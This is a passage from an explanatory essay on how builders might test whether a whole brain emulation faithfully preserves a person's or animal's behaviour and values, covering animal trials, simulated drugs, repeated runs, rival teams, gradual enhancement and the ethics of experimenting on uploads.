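Animals could supply some of this missing information, because researchers can record far more of a small brain before they scan it. They could record an animal's neurons and behaviour, build an emulation from the scan, and test the emulation against recordings its builders had not seen. Parts of this are already possible. Bae and colleagues recorded about 75,000 neurons in their mouse before they cut up the tissue. Jan-Matthis Lueckmann and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a young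 zebrafish for about two hours, and are mapping the same fish's wiring.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe such paired data as exceptionally rare. The best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, and most methods on this scale are too slow to detect single spikes. The recordings also last for minutes or hours, so they can't show whether an emulation would learn correctly over a month.

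Animals also have lasting individual traits. Gerit Linneweber and colleagues (2020) found that some fruit flies consistently walk more directly towards an object than others, partly because certain visual neurons are wired differently. A good emulation of one fly should reproduce that fly's habit.

Prairie voles could provide a closer test of values. Researchers could let a vole bond with a partner, scan its brain, and offer its emulation a choice between simulations of the partner and a stranger. If such emulations reliably preferred their partners, this would be direct evidence that an emulation can preserve a particular attachment. The test would need a good simulation of the partner's smell and many voles, because even 30 successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of about 10%.

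Researchers could also use emulated animals to measure how many faults the tests miss. Suppose they secretly put 50 faults into an emulated vole, such as a receptor density that is 30% too high, and the testers find 40 of them. This suggests that testers can find about 80% of faults of these kinds. If they also find 20 accidental faults, the emulation probably had about 25. That estimate is too low if accidental faults are harder to find than deliberate ones, which is likely for faults nobody has imagined.

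Some preparation can be done without animals. The Carboncopies Foundation's *The Brain Emulation Challenge* offers researchers images of artificial brain tissue. Teams try to reconstruct the circuit from the images, and the organisers can check the results exactly because the tissue's makers know its wiring and function. This is a good test of tracing and modelling, but only for mechanisms that the makers included. If the artificial tissue had no neuropeptides, for example, a team could ignore neuropeptides without lowering its score.

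### Simulated drugs

Builders could also disturb the upload in a controlled way by simulating a drug with known effects. Suppose the original person repeated Crockett's experiment before her scan, and the antidepressant citalopram raised her price for shocking a stranger from 44p to 73p. Builders could then simulate citalopram by slowing the removal of serotonin in the upload. If the upload's price also started at 44p but rose only to 50p, something in her serotonin system would probably be wrong, even though she had matched the original perfectly without the drug.

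A mismatch could also mean that the builders simulated the drug badly, or that one person's scores were noisy. Testing several drugs with different actions would help to separate these explanations. But a frail person can't safely take dozens of drugs, and for those she never took, builders could compare the upload only with typical patients. That comparison would still expose large faults, such as an upload staying alert under a heavy dose of a simulated anaesthetic.

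Testing drugs on the original might also change her. Linssen and Koene suggest giving uploads simulated drugs to induce mystical experiences, which builders could score with an existing questionnaire. Katherine MacLean and colleagues (2011) found that people who had such experiences on psilocybin became more open to new ideas and feelings, and remained so more than a year later. If the original takes psilocybin, she should take it well before her other tests, so that those tests measure the person the builders are about to scan.

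### Repeated runs and rival emulations

Builders could save the upload's state and run the same test from it many times, with different random noise in each run. She would never remember having taken it before. If the original takes a test k times and the upload takes it m times, and the noise is independent each time, the standard error becomes

√((1 − r)(1/k + 1/m))

| Tests of the original | Tests of the upload | Smallest difference that counts as real, if r = 0.8 |
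|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.3 |

Testing the original person repeatedly while she is alive is more useful than running the upload more times, because even a thousand runs can't make up for having tested her only once. Runs that start from one saved state also share whatever mood she was in at the time, so the builders should use states saved on many different days.

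Linssen and Koene also suggest comparing models with different settings to learn which errors matter. If builders weren't sure of a receptor density, they could try the lowest and highest plausible values. If the higher value made her much more likely to gamble, as in the casino example, they would need to measure the density more accurately. If changing another parameter made no difference to any choice, they could worry less about it. Builders could do all this without the original, but they couldn't test every combination of uncertain parameters.

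Two teams could also build emulations independently from one scan. If the uploads disagreed about whether to forgive a brother, at least one team would probably have made a mistake. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the uploads had kept the original's values, because both would share any fault in the scan. Suppose such a fault lowers both uploads' concern for others by 5 points. One team's own errors lower it by another point, and the other team's raise it by 2. The uploads end up 6 and 3 points below the original, but the teams can see only the 3-point gap between them.

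Independent teams also tend to make similar mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had 27 students write the same program independently, then ran a million tests. Several programs failed on the same test much more often than independent mistakes would explain. Emulation teams' mistakes would be even more alike if they all used the same textbook equations.

Sandberg and Bostrom propose comparing simplified models with a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution. This could show how much detail builders can remove before the model's behaviour changes. For example, the comparison would show the effect of simplifying dendrites, but not the effect of omitting a process that the gold standard model also lacked.

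### Long trials and small steps

Short tests can't show how an upload will handle a marriage, a job or a long quarrel. Builders could let the upload live for several years at normal human speed and ability, with ordinary responsibilities and people who knew the original. This trial might reveal problems like those of EVR, a patient who did well on psychological tests after brain surgery but could not hold a job.

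Running her at 100 times human speed would fit two years into about a week, but no living friend could keep up with her. A fast trial could reveal drift in her learning, while a slow one would be a better test of her relationships. Some builders could run both, although a company planning to sell her work might be reluctant to wait for the slow one.

A trial at human level would provide little evidence of how the upload would use much greater power. Builders could trick her into believing that she controlled a fortune, but she might detect the deception, which could damage her trust in them.

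If the builders did decide to enhance her, they could do it in small steps and retest her after each one, keeping a saved copy in case something went wrong. They should always compare her with the original, not just with the previous step. Suppose each step makes her 0.1 standard deviations less honest. A test that can't reliably detect changes below 1.2 standard deviations would almost never find the difference between one step and the next, yet after ten steps she would have shifted by one standard deviation. Comparing her scores with the original's would give the builders a chance of noticing the total change.

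The tests would also become less suitable as she became more capable. She might recognise what a dilemma was meant to measure, or face choices the original could never have understood. Builders could still ask how she treated her sister, but if they asked how to govern a society of uploads, they would have no answer from the original to compare with hers.

### What advanced AI could add

AI could speed up much of this work. It could trace neurons, fit models, search years of messages for examples of how the original person made decisions, and design questions that best distinguish one kind of fault from another. It could also control laboratory equipment and run many experiments on living neurons at once, though each experiment on a month of learning would still take a month.

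AI could not recover information that no longer exists. If two different brains would have produced the same scan and records, no AI, however intelligent, could tell which one the original person had. An AI could only estimate which was more likely, using what it had learned from other brains.

Such estimates could help more than the scan alone might suggest. A stored DNA sample could reveal some differences in the original's receptors, and the size of a synapse is a good indicator of its strength. But if the best available clue to a missing receptor density had a correlation of 0.6 with it, using that clue would reduce the typical error by only 20% compared with assuming the average, because √(1 − 0.6²) is 0.8.

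An AI trained on the original's letters and choices could also predict how she would have answered a new question, and builders could compare that prediction with the upload's answer. If the two differed, the AI might be the one that was wrong, especially about a situation unlike anything in her records. Builders should avoid using the same AI to construct the upload and to judge her, because it could overlook its own mistakes.

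### The ethics of testing

Testing an upload could mean experimenting on someone who can suffer. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. According to BioEdge, he would have researchers assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original animal, and treat it accordingly. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* gives the example that if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves the same cruel impulse.

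This caution is especially reasonable for tests of fidelity, because the more accurate an emulation is, the more likely it is to suffer as the original would have. For example, an emulated vole that passed a test by seeming to grieve for its partner might really be suffering. Emulation also would not spare real animals at first. According to Gizmodo, Sandberg says researchers will probably need to experiment on real animals to make accurate virtual ones.

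According to *The Interests of Digital Minds*, every project in the United Kingdom that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods needs a licence. Sandberg's analogy implies that a project using emulated voles should face a similar review, even if the law covers only living animals.

Early human uploads could be badly damaged. MercatorNet quotes Sandberg's argument that it would be wrong to switch off such an upload if it would be wrong to let a living person in the same condition die. A project might therefore have to look after many emulation "patients". Builders could pause an upload in distress until they knew how to help her, and she would presumably feel nothing in the meantime, but the pause would be much like death if they never restarted her.

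Running three million ten-minute trials would also produce about 57 years of experience. This might be acceptable if the upload were choosing how to divide some money, but not if each trial began with news that her daughter had died. She would hear it for the first time in every run, and deleting the run afterwards would not undo the distress. Builders could block her pain or fear during a test, but this could alter the responses they were trying to measure. They could reduce the harm by using animals, old records and mild situations wherever these would be enough.

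The original can agree to all this before the scan, but the upload would go through it, so she should be asked too. If she agreed and the builders then saved her state, every later run from that state would begin with someone who remembered agreeing. She might agree to surprise tests in general without knowing when they would happen. She should also be free to refuse, even though the builders couldn't tell whether a refusal came from a fault in the emulation or from ordinary reluctance.

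The philosopher Chomanski discusses how vulnerable emulations would be and what might protect them. An upload would depend on her builders for her body, her surroundings and her continued existence, and they might have money at stake in her test results. An independent body could decide whether anyone may alter her or switch her off, and guarantee that a poor result would not lead to her deletion. This would protect her and give her less reason to hide that something felt wrong.
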